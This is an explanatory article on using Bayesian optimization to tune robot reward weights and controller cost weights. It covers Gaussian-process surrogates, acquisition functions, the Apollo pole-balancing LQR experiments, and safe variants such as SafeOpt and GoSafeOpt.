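# Bayesian optimization of robot reward weights against simulation and hardware metrics

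## How a search over reward weights works

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. A learning algorithm runs the policy in a simulator or on a real machine, scores each moment of its behaviour with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. For robots, this reward, also called the training reward, is usually a weighted sum of several terms. One term might grow as the robot gets closer to a commanded speed, while others subtract for motor torque or jerky motion. The coefficients on these terms, called reward weights, set how much each term counts.

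People mostly set the weights by hand. They start with a simple reward such as distance travelled, train a policy, watch it, add a term or change a weight, and train again until the robot moves acceptably. Researchers jokingly call this "graduate student descent", according to a footnote in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of automated reward design. Alternatively, a program can run a second search around the training. It proposes weights, waits for the training to finish, gets a score for the finished controller and proposes new weights.

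Bayesian optimization is a method for running such a search when each score takes a lot of time or effort to obtain. It fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the weights and uses that model to decide which weights to try next. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work by Kushner in 1964 and dates its first use on robot hardware to 2007, when Lizotte and colleagues tuned a robot's gait.

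### Why total reward cannot rank the weights

Humanoid is a simulated two-legged body that many reinforcement learning papers use as a test. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, describe its standard training reward as four aims collapsed into one number: high speed, a long time alive (that is, without falling), low control cost and low impact cost. With a weight on each term, the reward at one time step is

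$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{speed} + w_2 \cdot \text{alive} - w_3 \cdot \text{control} - w_4 \cdot \text{impact}$$

where "alive" is 1 for as long as the robot stays up.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a walking policy averages a speed of 1, a control cost of 2 and an impact cost of 0.5. With weights of 1 on speed, 1 on staying alive and 0.1 on each cost, it earns 1 + 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.75 per step. If the weight on staying alive is raised to 5 and the robot is trained again, the new policy might stand still, with speed 0, control cost 0.5 and no impact. It would earn 5 − 0.05 = 4.95 per step, almost three times the total reward of the policy that walks.

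The training worked correctly, but the two totals are in different units because changing the weights changed the scale. Doubling all four weights, for example, would turn the walker's 1.75 into 3.5 without changing how it walks. A search that picked weights by total reward would push the two bonus weights to their upper limits and the two penalty weights to their lower limits, largely regardless of what the robot did.

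So the search needs a fixed score that does not contain the weights, called the outer metric. It could be the average gap between commanded and actual speed, the energy the robot uses per metre, the share of runs in which it falls, or the result of a robot trial, which is one run of the controller on the physical robot.

### The nested problem

Write $w$ for the list of weights, $A(w)$ for the policy that the learning algorithm produces when it trains under those weights, and $F$ for the outer metric. The task is then to find

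$$w^* = \arg\max_{w} F(A(w))$$

This line contains two optimizations, one inside the other. The inner loop is the training in $A$, which raises the training reward while the reward weights stay fixed. The outer loop varies $w$ and uses only the value of $F$. Each pass of the outer loop yields one candidate, which consists of a set of weights and the policy trained with them. When the metric is an error or a cost, the search minimizes it instead. Training is random, so the same weights give a different policy under a different seed (the number that fixes the randomness of a run). The quantity of interest is therefore the average, $\mathbb{E}[F(A(w))]$.

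The terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" are also used more widely in automated reinforcement learning. In *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) survey methods that search over the undecided parts of a training pipeline, from a single learning setting to the choice of algorithm. They index environment steps in the inner loop separately from trials in the outer loop. Reward weights can be treated as another undecided part of the pipeline.

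The formula is called the reward design problem. It comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, a 2009 conference paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto that put reward in an evolutionary setting. An animal's sense of pleasure guides its learning, and its reproductive success measures how good that sense of pleasure was to be born with. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three researchers and Jonathan Sorg, then gave a general definition. The optimal reward function is the one that maximizes expected fitness over a distribution of environments and the lifetimes an agent might have in them. This definition allows any reward function that the agent can represent. A weight search is the narrow case in which somebody has already written the terms and only the coefficients are free.

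Even if $F$ measures what the designer wants, there are reasons not to train on it directly. Faust and colleagues point out that an agent may have to explore for a prohibitively long time before it finds any improvement in a raw task metric. Singh and colleagues give a more general reason, which they illustrate with a small experiment. Their agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes that can hold food. It eats only if it opens a closed box and takes the food on the very next step, and its fitness is the amount it eats in a lifetime. They scored 54,000 reward functions by letting agents learn under each. In one version of the experiment, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function they found for that version penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05), so the agent practised opening boxes while they were empty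 and was ready when food arrived. A reward given only for eating would not have encouraged this practice. Other reward functions in the search led the agent to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it ate less under those.

The lesson carries over to robots with one qualification. Singh and colleagues can guarantee that the optimal reward does at least as well as the fitness itself because they require the fitness to be one of the candidate rewards. A search over weights on speed, time alive, control and impact does not include the fitness if the outer metric is, say, falls on the real robot. The best weights may therefore still be poor, and more searching will not supply a missing term. The learner's limits also matter. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Sorg and colleagues with showing that a learned reward can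 be worthwhile even when the designer's own reward is known, notably because the policy's representation is limited.

Fixing the outer metric removes the problem of scale, but the designer must then specify that metric well. A controller can score well on $F$ without the behaviour that $F$ was meant to measure, which is called metric gaming. Stenger and colleagues give the example of tuning a tracking controller for low energy use with no limit on the tracking error. The best solution sets every gain to zero, so the machine does nothing and uses no energy. Learned policies game metrics in less obvious ways. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* scored policies on walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, using the reward function that ships with each task as the outer metric. Nine of 67 trained policies got above 75% of that score, and human raters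 judged all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the paper's authors, so their ratings are weak evidence about naturalness in general, but the gaming was also visible without ratings, since two hand-scripted policies reached comparable scores by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

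The remaining difficulty is that $F(A(w))$ is slow to evaluate. It has no formula to differentiate, and the only way to learn its value at a given $w$ is to run the inner loop. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) puts one evaluation at hours of training for robot control tasks and a full search at hundreds of hours. Because evaluations take so long, it is worth choosing the next $w$ carefully, and Bayesian optimization uses extra computation to make that choice.

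### A model of the score

The statistical model that stands in for the unknown function is the surrogate model, and in robotics it is nearly always a Gaussian process. To see what that is, take the outer metric to be tracking error in metres per second and write $f(w)$ for the true average error under weights $w$. Before any training, $f$ is unknown everywhere. A Gaussian process treats the unknown values at any finite set of weights as draws from a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients specify it. A mean function $m$ gives the expected score before any data, and people usually make it a constant. A kernel $k(w, w')$ gives the covariance between the scores at two settings, so it encodes how much a result at one setting reveals about the other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

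$$k(w,w') = s^2 \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(w_i - w_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the typical spread of scores around the mean, and $\ell_i$ is the length-scale for weight $i$, which is how far that weight has to move before the score changes much. Under this kernel, the scores at two settings one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation drops to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three, where the score at one setting barely helps predict the score at the other. A weight that hardly affects the score gets a long length-scale, so the model uses a result at one value of that weight to predict scores across a wide range of its values. The Matérn kernels, the other popular family, work the same way but allow rougher functions.

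Each finished candidate supplies an observation $y_i = f(w_i) + \varepsilon_i$. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ covers random starting positions, disturbances during the test and the luck of the training seed, and the standard model gives it a normal distribution with the same variance $\sigma_n^2$ everywhere. Conditioning the Gaussian process on all observations so far gives a prediction for any untested $w$, again a normal distribution, with mean and variance

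$$\mu(w) = m + \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m), \qquad \sigma^2(w) = k(w,w) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

where $K$ holds the covariances among the tested settings and $\mathbf{k}$ the covariances between those settings and $w$.

With a single observation, the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. Suppose the prior mean error is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the first candidate has a measured error of 0.30. At the tested weights, the model now predicts 0.308 with a standard deviation of 0.029. The prediction stays slightly above 0.30 because part of the good result may be due to noise. One length-scale away, the prediction is 0.344 ± 0.081, and three length-scales away it is back to the prior, at about 0.40 ± 0.10. The rest of the method relies only on the mean being low near good results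 and the spread being wide far from any result.

Nobody knows the length-scales and the noise level beforehand, so the software estimates them from the same few observations. These estimates can be bad early in a search. Stenger and colleagues recommend placing priors on these parameters to keep them in a plausible range.

Reward weights fit the model poorly in two ways. The assumption of equal noise everywhere is doubtful if some weights reliably produce a robot that walks, while others produce one that walks under one seed and falls under the next. Some candidates also yield no usable score, because training failed or the robot crashed before the test ended. A common fix is to give these candidates a fixed bad score, but this creates an abrupt drop in a function that the kernel models as smooth, and choosing the penalty well takes knowledge of the task.

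### Choosing the next candidate

The acquisition function uses the surrogate's predictions to score how useful it would be to test each untested $w$, and the search tests the $w$ with the highest score. Finding that $w$ requires evaluating only the surrogate, which takes seconds even if it is evaluated thousands of times, while a training run takes hours.

Expected improvement is one of the standard rules. If the best error so far is $f_{\text{best}}$, a new candidate with error $f$ improves on it by $f_{\text{best}} - f$ when that is positive and by zero otherwise. The average of this quantity over the surrogate's normal prediction has a closed form:

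$$\text{EI}(w) = (f_{\text{best}} - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f_{\text{best}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\varphi$ its density.

Suppose the best tracking error so far is 0.30, and two settings are candidates for the next test. Candidate A is close to earlier successes, with a predicted error of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Candidate B is in a region with few tests, with a predicted error of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

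For A, $z$ = 0.02 / 0.02 = 1, so the expected improvement is 0.02 × 0.841 + 0.02 × 0.242, or about 0.022. For B, $z$ = −0.01 / 0.08 = −0.125, and the expected improvement is −0.01 × 0.450 + 0.08 × 0.396, or about 0.027.

| Candidate | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 0.30 | Expected improvement | μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.02 | 84% | 0.022 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 45% | 0.027 | 0.15 |

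The search tests B, although its predicted error is higher than both A's and the current best. A will probably reduce the error slightly. B probably won't reduce it, but if it does, the reduction may be large. A bad result wastes only one training run, since the search keeps the best candidate it already has. It also reduces the uncertainty in that region, and the search may then choose A in the next round.

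The other classic rule is the upper confidence bound. When the goal is a high score, it picks the setting with the largest $\mu + \beta\sigma$. When the goal is a low error, it picks the setting with the smallest $\mu - \beta\sigma$, an optimistic guess at how low the error might be. The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. With $\beta$ = 2, the bounds are 0.24 for A and 0.15 for B, so this rule also picks B. With $\beta$ = 0.5, both bounds are 0.27, and with any smaller $\beta$ the rule picks A. Stenger and colleagues consider this sensitivity a drawback, because the values of $\beta$ that guarantee convergence in theory can lead to too much exploration in practice.

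Expected improvement has its own weakness when scores are noisy. Its derivation treats $f_{\text{best}}$ as known, but the lowest recorded error may be low only because of noise. Stenger and colleagues advise against the textbook version for noisy problems, though they concede that it may often be fine, given how many robotics papers use it. For noisy problems with few parameters, they prefer max-value entropy search, which picks the test expected to reveal the most about the optimum's value. For the final answer, they recommend the tested setting with the lowest predicted mean rather than the one with the lowest recorded error.

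The search first tests a few weight settings spread over the allowed range. Stenger and colleagues suggest the number of weights plus four, which means eight trainings for the four-term walker. The search then fits the surrogate, maximizes the acquisition function, runs the inner loop at the chosen weights, adds the score to the data and repeats until the budget runs out. *PRISM* (2026) applies this loop with a Gaussian process and expected improvement to a two-armed robot. The weights there belong to a planner's cost function, so the inner loop involves no learning. Each candidate is tested in one simulated episode of planning and moving, with a new random robot configuration, object position and target. Randomizing the episodes makes each score noisier, but the resulting weights should not depend on one lucky arrangement of the scene.

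### Logarithms and a redundant weight

Reward weights on the same robot can differ by factors of thousands because the reward terms have different physical units, and nobody may know the right order of magnitude for a given weight. Searches therefore often work with the logarithm of a weight.

A torque penalty might have a weight anywhere between 0.0001 and 1. On an ordinary scale, 90% of that range lies between 0.1 and 1, and less than a thousandth of it lies between 0.0001 and 0.001, so initial settings drawn evenly from the range would almost never include the small values. The surrogate's usual kernels are also a problem because they are stationary, which means that they depend only on the distance between two settings. The weights 0.0001 and 0.001 are 0.0009 apart, so the model treats them as practically the same point, although one penalizes torque ten times as heavily as the other.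 On a logarithmic scale, each factor of ten takes up a quarter of the range, and one length-scale can work for all of it. However, a logarithmic scale has no zero, so the search can make a term very weak but can never switch it off.

One of the four weights is also redundant. Multiplying all four by the same positive constant $c$ multiplies every policy's total reward by $c$, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For example, the optimal policy under the weights (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1) is also optimal under (10, 10, 1, 1). In principle only the ratios between the weights matter, so one can fix the speed weight at 1 and search over the other three.

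But $A(w)$ is the policy a learning algorithm finds in a limited time, which may not be optimal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) starts from the observation that many reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour, but an agent learns faster from some of them than from others. Even the overall scale of the reward can affect learning. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward. If the size of that bonus is fixed, multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as cutting the bonus to a tenth, so the agent explores less. Larger rewards also produce larger errors in the learner's value estimates, and hence larger updates, unless the software normalizes rewards first.

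The box experiment of Singh and colleagues has a related effect from shifting rewards instead of scaling them. They point out that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Yet an agent with a slightly negative reward for being hungry got far more food than one with zero reward for it. The agent's initial value estimates were close to zero, so under negative rewards every action it had not yet tried looked better than the ones it had, and it explored efficiently. (Their agent's life has a fixed length. For a walker whose episode ends when it falls, a constant added at every step is a bonus for staying up, and it can change the optimum.)

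The search can either fix one weight or leave all of them free. Fixing one removes a dimension, which saves training runs. If all the weights are free, the search can also adjust their overall scale, which changes a hidden learning setting, but it then has to cover a direction along which the score may barely change.

### Other ways to search

The simplest alternative is a grid. Five values for each of four weights make 625 candidates, which would keep one machine busy for 52 days at two hours of training each. With ten weights, the count is close to ten million. Singh and colleagues could evaluate 54,000 reward functions only because a grid world takes very little computation to simulate. Random search draws each candidate independently. It suits problems in which only a few weights matter, since 625 random candidates try 625 different values of an important weight where the grid tries five.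 Sobol sampling spreads the points more evenly. None of these methods uses earlier scores to choose later candidates, but CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) does. It draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones and reshapes its spread to follow the directions that worked. It builds no model of the score, has little overhead and can train a whole batch in parallel, but it generally needs more evaluations than Bayesian optimization. Stenger and colleagues cite comparisons on synthetic functions, in machine learning and in robotics in which Bayesian optimization was more sample-efficient. They still advise including CMA-ES or a similar method when the budget is large, since the advantage of Bayesian optimization shrinks as each evaluation takes fewer resources.

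Li and colleagues search over reward functions written as code, and they reject surrogate models for that problem. They argue that a statistical model would need many full training runs before it became useful, and that methods like CMA-ES do not apply to a discrete space of programs. These objections seem right for programs, but much less serious when the reward terms are fixed and only four weights remain to be tuned. The two problems also overlap. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most reward programs written by language models are weighted sums, and that later rounds of revision mainly tune the coefficients.

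### Where the method stands in robotics

A 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 papers in which Bayesian optimization tuned a controller directly on hardware. Of these, 28 involve locomotion and 26 use laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and quadrotors. Some tune the cost weights of a classical controller, beginning in 2016 with a robot arm that balances a pole. Just over half of the papers (57) use the plain method with no extensions, and only one uses a surrogate other than a Gaussian process. The large majority tune fewer than ten parameters, so most of the hardware evidence does not cover training rewards with a dozen or more terms.

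The review also includes a small benchmark in which a simulated cart must swing up a pole. Each search tuned four controller parameters over 40 evaluations, and each method was repeated 20 times. Sobol sampling, which uses no surrogate, ended at a median cost of 4,647. A numerically improved form of expected improvement reached 4,310, max-value entropy search 4,321 and the confidence bound 4,357. The reduction of about 7% from Sobol sampling to expected improvement is statistically significant, but the differences among the three acquisition functions are not, even though much of the literature is about choosing between them. The benchmark covers one easy task with narrow parameter ranges, and the review presents it more as a template for reporting results than as a finding.

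Their advice on reporting also applies to metric gaming. They recommend that papers show the tuned system's trajectories next to its score, because the score can improve without the behaviour improving.

Almost none of this evidence concerns policies trained by reinforcement learning. The review mainly contrasts Bayesian optimization, which tunes a few parameters in a controller whose structure an engineer already trusts and can work with tens of experiments, with deep reinforcement learning, which fits thousands or millions of network parameters from millions of interactions. It mentions reward shaping among the settings that an outer search could tune on top of the learning, but its count of hardware papers excludes searches that run only in simulation. The review identifies the lack of realistic public benchmarks as a central gap, and the same group's first step towards filling it has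 34 variants of two tasks, a cart with a pole and a set of connected water tanks. Benchmarking a walking robot takes much more computation because the robot has to be retrained for every new set of weights.

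## A robot arm balancing a pole: cost weights tuned on hardware

Apollo, a humanoid robot at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, balances a pole with its arm. *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization* (Marco, Hennig and colleagues, 2016) describes a search that varied the cost weights of Apollo's balancing controller and scored each candidate on the real arm. A computer solves for the controller directly from the weights, without learning, so the same weights always give the same controller. Nearly all the search time is therefore spent running the robot, and the results don't depend on a training seed.

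### The controller

Apollo holds a handle with a hinge, on which the pole stands and can tip in one plane. The arm has seven joints, but the balancing controller issues a single command, the hand's acceleration $u$. It computes this command from the pole's angle $\psi$ and angular velocity $\dot\psi$, and the hand's position $s$ and velocity $\dot s$.

The controller is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design for keeping a system near a resting point. The design needs a linear model of how the angle, position and velocities change from one millisecond to the next. It also needs a quadratic cost to minimize:

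$$J = \text{average of } \big(q_1\psi^2 + q_2\dot\psi^2 + q_3 s^2 + q_4\dot s^2 + R\,u^2\big)$$

The first four terms penalize a pole or hand that strays from its resting state, and the last penalizes effort. Given the model and the weights, a standard equation yields the four multipliers, or gains, that turn the measurements into the command with the lowest $J$.

### Design weights and performance weights

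If the model were exact, an engineer could put the weights that express the goal into the LQR equation and use the resulting controller. On the real arm, that controller may not be the best one, because the dynamics are nonlinear, the model's parameters are slightly off and the measurements are noisy. Marco and colleagues therefore use the quadratic cost twice, with different weights each time, following a 2014 paper by Trimpe and colleagues.

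The performance weights express the goal and stay fixed. They are 1 on the pole's angle, 100 on its angular velocity, 10 on the hand's position, 200 on the hand's velocity and 10 on the commanded acceleration. The velocities get large weights because the researchers wanted quiet motion. The search varies the design weights, which go into the LQR equation. The design weights correspond to reward weights, and the cost under the performance weights is the outer metric.

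For each candidate, the computer solves for the gains and the arm balances the pole for two minutes. The score is the average cost under the performance weights, excluding the first 30 seconds so that small differences in the starting position do not count. The design weights are not used for scoring because the search could then lower the cost just by shrinking them. *PRISM*, the search over a two-armed robot's planner, separates the weights in the same way. Its fixed score is the sum of a cost at every step and a final cost for failing the task.

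The search varied the cost weights rather than the four gains themselves. This excludes many bad controllers in advance, because the LQR equation never produces gains that would destabilize the modelled pole and leaves out gains with poor robustness. A whole humanoid with many motors would also have far fewer weights than gains. The researchers kept the design weight on acceleration at 10, which rules out no controllers because the LQR gains depend only on the ratios between the weights.

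A controller cannot lower this score by doing nothing, because the pole would fall. But since nobody pushes the pole during a trial and the score excludes the start, a controller that keeps an undisturbed pole steady but recovers badly from a push could score well.

### Entropy Search

The acquisition function was Entropy Search, from *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization* (2011). It favours settings where a trial would reveal the most about the location of the best setting, whereas expected improvement and the confidence bound favour settings that might score well.

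The Gaussian process implies a probability for each setting that it has the lowest true cost. One could estimate these probabilities by drawing many cost functions from the process and counting how often each setting comes out lowest. Entropy Search approximates them on a grid and measures how concentrated they are with the relative entropy

$$H = \int p_{\min}(\theta)\,\log\frac{p_{\min}(\theta)}{b(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

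where $\theta$ is a setting of the weights, $p_{\min}$ is the distribution over the best setting and $b$ is the uniform distribution. Suppose there are only four settings and each has a 25% chance of being the best, so that $H$ = 0. If one trial would probably change the chances to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, $H$ would rise to 0.05. If another would change them to 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it would rise to 0.45. The search runs the second trial, even if the pole will probably fall during it.

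Entropy Search makes sense when only the final controller matters. A robot that improves its gait while it works needs every trial to go reasonably well, but Apollo's trials served only to find a good final design, and the researchers could stop the arm safely if a controller failed. Entropy Search takes several seconds to pick a trial, which is short compared with two minutes of balancing. At the end, it returns the setting with the highest probability of being the best. According to Stenger and colleagues, max-value entropy search needs less computation because it targets the lowest cost value instead of the setting that produces it.

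The researchers did not test other acquisition functions on Apollo, so the experiment provides no evidence that Entropy Search beats expected improvement on a robot. They leave that comparison to future work.

### Three searches

In the first search, Apollo balanced a short pole, and the LQR design used the best available model of it. The search varied only the two velocity weights, each between 0.5 and 500. It began with five trials, one using the performance weights as the design weights and four at the corners of the range. Bayesian optimization then selected 20 more. In five tests of each controller, the average cost fell from 1.12 with the starting controller to 0.76 with the final one, a reported improvement of 31.9%.

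For the second search, they mounted a pole twice as long but kept the model of the short one. The starting controller was now unstable. After 20 trials, the search returned a controller that balanced the long pole with an average cost of 0.059. (This does not compare with the 0.76 of the first search, since a longer pole tips more slowly and is easier to balance.)

The third search again used the long pole and the wrong model, but it varied all four weights on the pole and the hand. It reached its final setting after 46 trials, and four more brought no improvement. That setting had an average cost of 0.040, about 32% below the result with two weights.

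| Weights | Pole angle | Pole angular velocity | Hand position | Hand velocity | Cost in five trials (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 1 | 100 | 10 | 200 | – |
| Short pole, two design weights | 1 (fixed) | 0.5 | 10 (fixed) | 140 | 0.76 ± 0.058 |
| Long pole, two design weights | 1 (fixed) | 162.5 | 10 (fixed) | 0.5 | 0.059 ± 0.012 |
| Long pole, four design weights | 4.21 | 186.75 | 4.3 | 0.25 | 0.040 ± 0.0031 |

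The improvement on the short pole is much larger than the variation between repeated trials, where the starting controller's score had a standard deviation of 0.11. But the repeats measure only how much one controller's score varies. Each search gave one final result, so nobody knows how often a second search would do as well. The gain from tuning four weights instead of two could come from the extra weights, the extra trials, or both.

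The first search's 25 trials took at most 50 minutes of balancing, and the third search's 50 trials took at most 100 minutes. These times exclude the time between trials and some preliminary experiments to choose the surrogate's settings. Marco and colleagues concede that grid search or manual tuning could probably have solved the two-weight problem, but they consider four weights already difficult to tune by hand.

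### Why the best design weights were not the performance weights

On the short pole, the score charges 100 for the pole's angular velocity and 200 for the hand's velocity, yet the best design weights were 0.5 and 140. A smaller example shows how a wrong model can cause this. Suppose one number $x$ has to stay near zero and changes from step to step according to

$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2\,x + b\,u + \text{noise}$$

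where the noise has variance 1 and $b$ is the strength of the motor. Without control, $x$ grows by 20% per step. The controller applies $u = -fx$, and the engineer wants the lowest average of $x^2 + u^2$, so both performance weights are 1. With a design weight $q$ on $x^2$ and 1 on $u^2$, the LQR design finds the gain $f$ from

$$p = q + \frac{1.44\,p}{1 + b^2 p}, \qquad f = \frac{1.2\,b\,p}{1 + b^2 p}$$

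Suppose the model has $b$ = 1 but the real motor is half as strong, with $b$ = 0.5. If the engineer designs with $q$ = 1, the model gives a gain of $f$ = 0.79. The average cost on the real system, $(1+f^2)/(1-(1.2-0.5f)^2)$, is then 4.59. The best gain for the real system is 1.17, which lowers the cost by 17% to 3.81. To get that gain from the wrong model, the engineer has to raise $q$ to about 39. The higher weight compensates for the motor being weaker than the model assumes and doesn't mean that the engineer cares 39 times as much about $x$.

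Apollo's design weights probably compensate for errors in the same way, though the paper does not specify which ones. One plausible error is in the pole's angular velocity. The software computes this velocity from successive camera readings of the angle and then smooths it, which adds a delay that the LQR model does not include. A high design weight on the velocity could make the controller react too strongly to an outdated signal.

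The design weights don't reliably show what matters for balancing. On the long pole, the search put a high weight on the pole's angular velocity and almost none on the hand's velocity, reversing the earlier pattern. In all three searches, one velocity weight ended at the lowest value allowed, so the best value may be lower. The weights also suit only the model and pole for which the search chose them, and would probably be wrong if the model were corrected.

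A search can also adjust the model instead of the weights. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does this for neural networks that imitate model predictive control, a method that repeatedly uses a model to plan a short way ahead. The network takes the system's physical parameters as inputs, so the search can change these parameters without retraining the network. On a cart with a pole and on a small one-wheeled robot, the controllers improved within 20 experiments, or 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. Both searches started from parameters with which the controller already completed the task.

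### What a failed run should cost

Some design weights made Apollo unstable. When the arm exceeded its limits on acceleration or hand position, the researchers stopped the trial and recorded a fixed cost of 3.0 in the two-weight searches and 5.0 in the four-weight search. They aimed to set this cost slightly above that of a stable but poor controller.

The surrogate treats this invented number as a measurement, so the number affects predictions for untested weights. For example, a surrogate might have one weight, a squared exponential kernel, a prior mean of 1, a prior standard deviation of 1 and negligible noise. A stable controller has scored 0.8, and another controller one length-scale away has failed.

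| Untested setting | Predicted cost if a failure counts as 3 | Predicted cost if it counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two | 1.99 | 3.09 |
| Half a length-scale beyond the stable controller | 0.12 | −0.55 |

The higher penalty makes the setting in the middle look much worse, although it may well be stable. On the other side of the stable controller, the smooth curve keeps falling and predicts a negative cost, which is impossible for a sum of squares, so the search could waste trials there. A lower penalty distorts the predictions less, but if it is too low, a fall looks hardly worse than clumsy balancing. Failures also affect the estimated length-scales and spread of scores, because the software fits these to the same data.

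On Apollo, the researchers started the four-weight search with the penalty and surrogate settings from the earlier searches, but restarted it twice to adjust them. They call the changes slight, but the penalty went from 3.0 to 5.0 and the expected spread of scores from 0.2 to 0.75. Some of the manual tuning had therefore moved from the controller to the search settings. Unstable controllers appeared throughout the 50 trials, as expected from an acquisition function that ignores the cost of individual trials.

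### Searches that avoid failures

Apollo's arm could stop without damage, but a flying robot usually can't. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned a small drone with SafeOpt, a form of safe Bayesian optimization, which tries to keep every trial acceptable, not only the final controller. The search needs at least one setting known to be safe and a limit on how bad a score may get. It may then test a setting only if even a pessimistic prediction of its score stays within the limit.

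Suppose the highest acceptable cost is 1.2 and the pessimistic prediction is the mean plus two standard deviations. A setting with a predicted cost of 0.9 ± 0.1 is allowed, because its pessimistic cost is 1.1. A setting predicted at 0.7 ± 0.3 is probably better, but it is not allowed because its pessimistic cost is 1.3. Among the allowed settings, SafeOpt considers those that could be the best and those that could show further settings to be safe. It tests whichever of these has the most uncertain cost. The safe region grows outwards from the starting point.

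The drone had to move one metre sideways, and a quadratic cost scored each five-second trial. The search varied two feedback gains (not cost weights) over a grid of 10,000 combinations. None of its 30 experiments fell below the safety threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with an unstable controller, in the corner of the grid where the surrogate was least certain.

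The threshold in that experiment applied to the performance score. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, 2023) extends the method to several safety limits separate from the score. This matters when a controller can score well while another quantity, such as a motor's temperature, gets too high.

SafeOpt could have tuned the controller for Apollo's short pole, where the starting controller was stable. It could not have begun the two-weight search on the long pole, because the starting controller failed and the researchers did not yet know a safe one. It could have begun the four-weight search from the stable controller that the two-weight search found. SafeOpt can also miss good controllers that lie beyond an unsafe region.

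*Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Widmer, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses GoSafeOpt, a successor to SafeOpt that can cross gaps between safe regions. After it has explored the known safe region, it tries settings outside it and monitors the robot during the run. If the robot gets close to a state from which no known safe setting could recover it, the algorithm switches to a backup setting. The method also treats the gait as an input to the surrogate model, so data from trotting helps it tune crawling.

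Widmer and colleagues tuned the feedback gains of a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and scored how closely its joints followed their planned motion. A trial counted as unsafe if the tracking error exceeded a limit at any moment. Their search method, GoSafeOpt, found good gains for a trot and a crawl in 50 learning steps, without a violation in any of three repetitions. In simulation, an unconstrained search broke the limit in 4.7% of evaluations for trotting and 8% for crawling, while GoSafeOpt never broke it and performed nearly as well.

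Joint tracking measures walking quality only indirectly, since a robot could follow a fragile plan perfectly. So the researchers also pushed the robot and put socks on its feet to make them slip. It recovered with the tuned gains but tended to fall with the starting gains.

The safety guarantees behind these methods are weaker in practice than in theory. The width of the pessimistic prediction has to depend on how abruptly the true score can change, which nobody knows before the search. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proven width with a rule of thumb. For example, Berkenkamp and colleagues used two standard deviations on the drone. The rule may still produce cautious behaviour, but the proof no longer applies. Stenger and colleagues mention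 a study by Wischnewski and colleagues in which wrong surrogate settings led to safety violations.

The proven width requires an upper bound on the score function's norm, which measures how large and uneven the function is relative to the chosen kernel. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this bound from what they know about a machine. According to *PACSBO* (2024), a bound that is too high makes the search overcautious, and one that is too low can make it unsafe. Both *PACSBO* and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimate the norm during the search, and the latter proves safety guarantees for its algorithm.

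Fiedler and colleagues propose a limit on the cost's slope instead, which engineers can sometimes get from physics or a detailed simulation. If the highest acceptable cost is 1.2, a trial measures 0.8, the noise is at most 0.1 and the cost rises by at most 1 per unit of the parameter, then every setting within 0.3 units is safe. This guarantee depends on the slope limit, which may not hold near the edge of stability. In the example with the weak motor, the average cost goes to infinity as the controller approaches instability, so no finite slope limit covers the whole range.

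### Searches that learn from failures

If failures do little damage, the search can allow them without assigning them made-up scores. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) propose replacing heuristics such as the fixed penalty in the Apollo experiment with two models. The first predicts the score and learns only from successful trials. The second predicts whether a trial will succeed, and it learns from a failed trial only that the robot failed.

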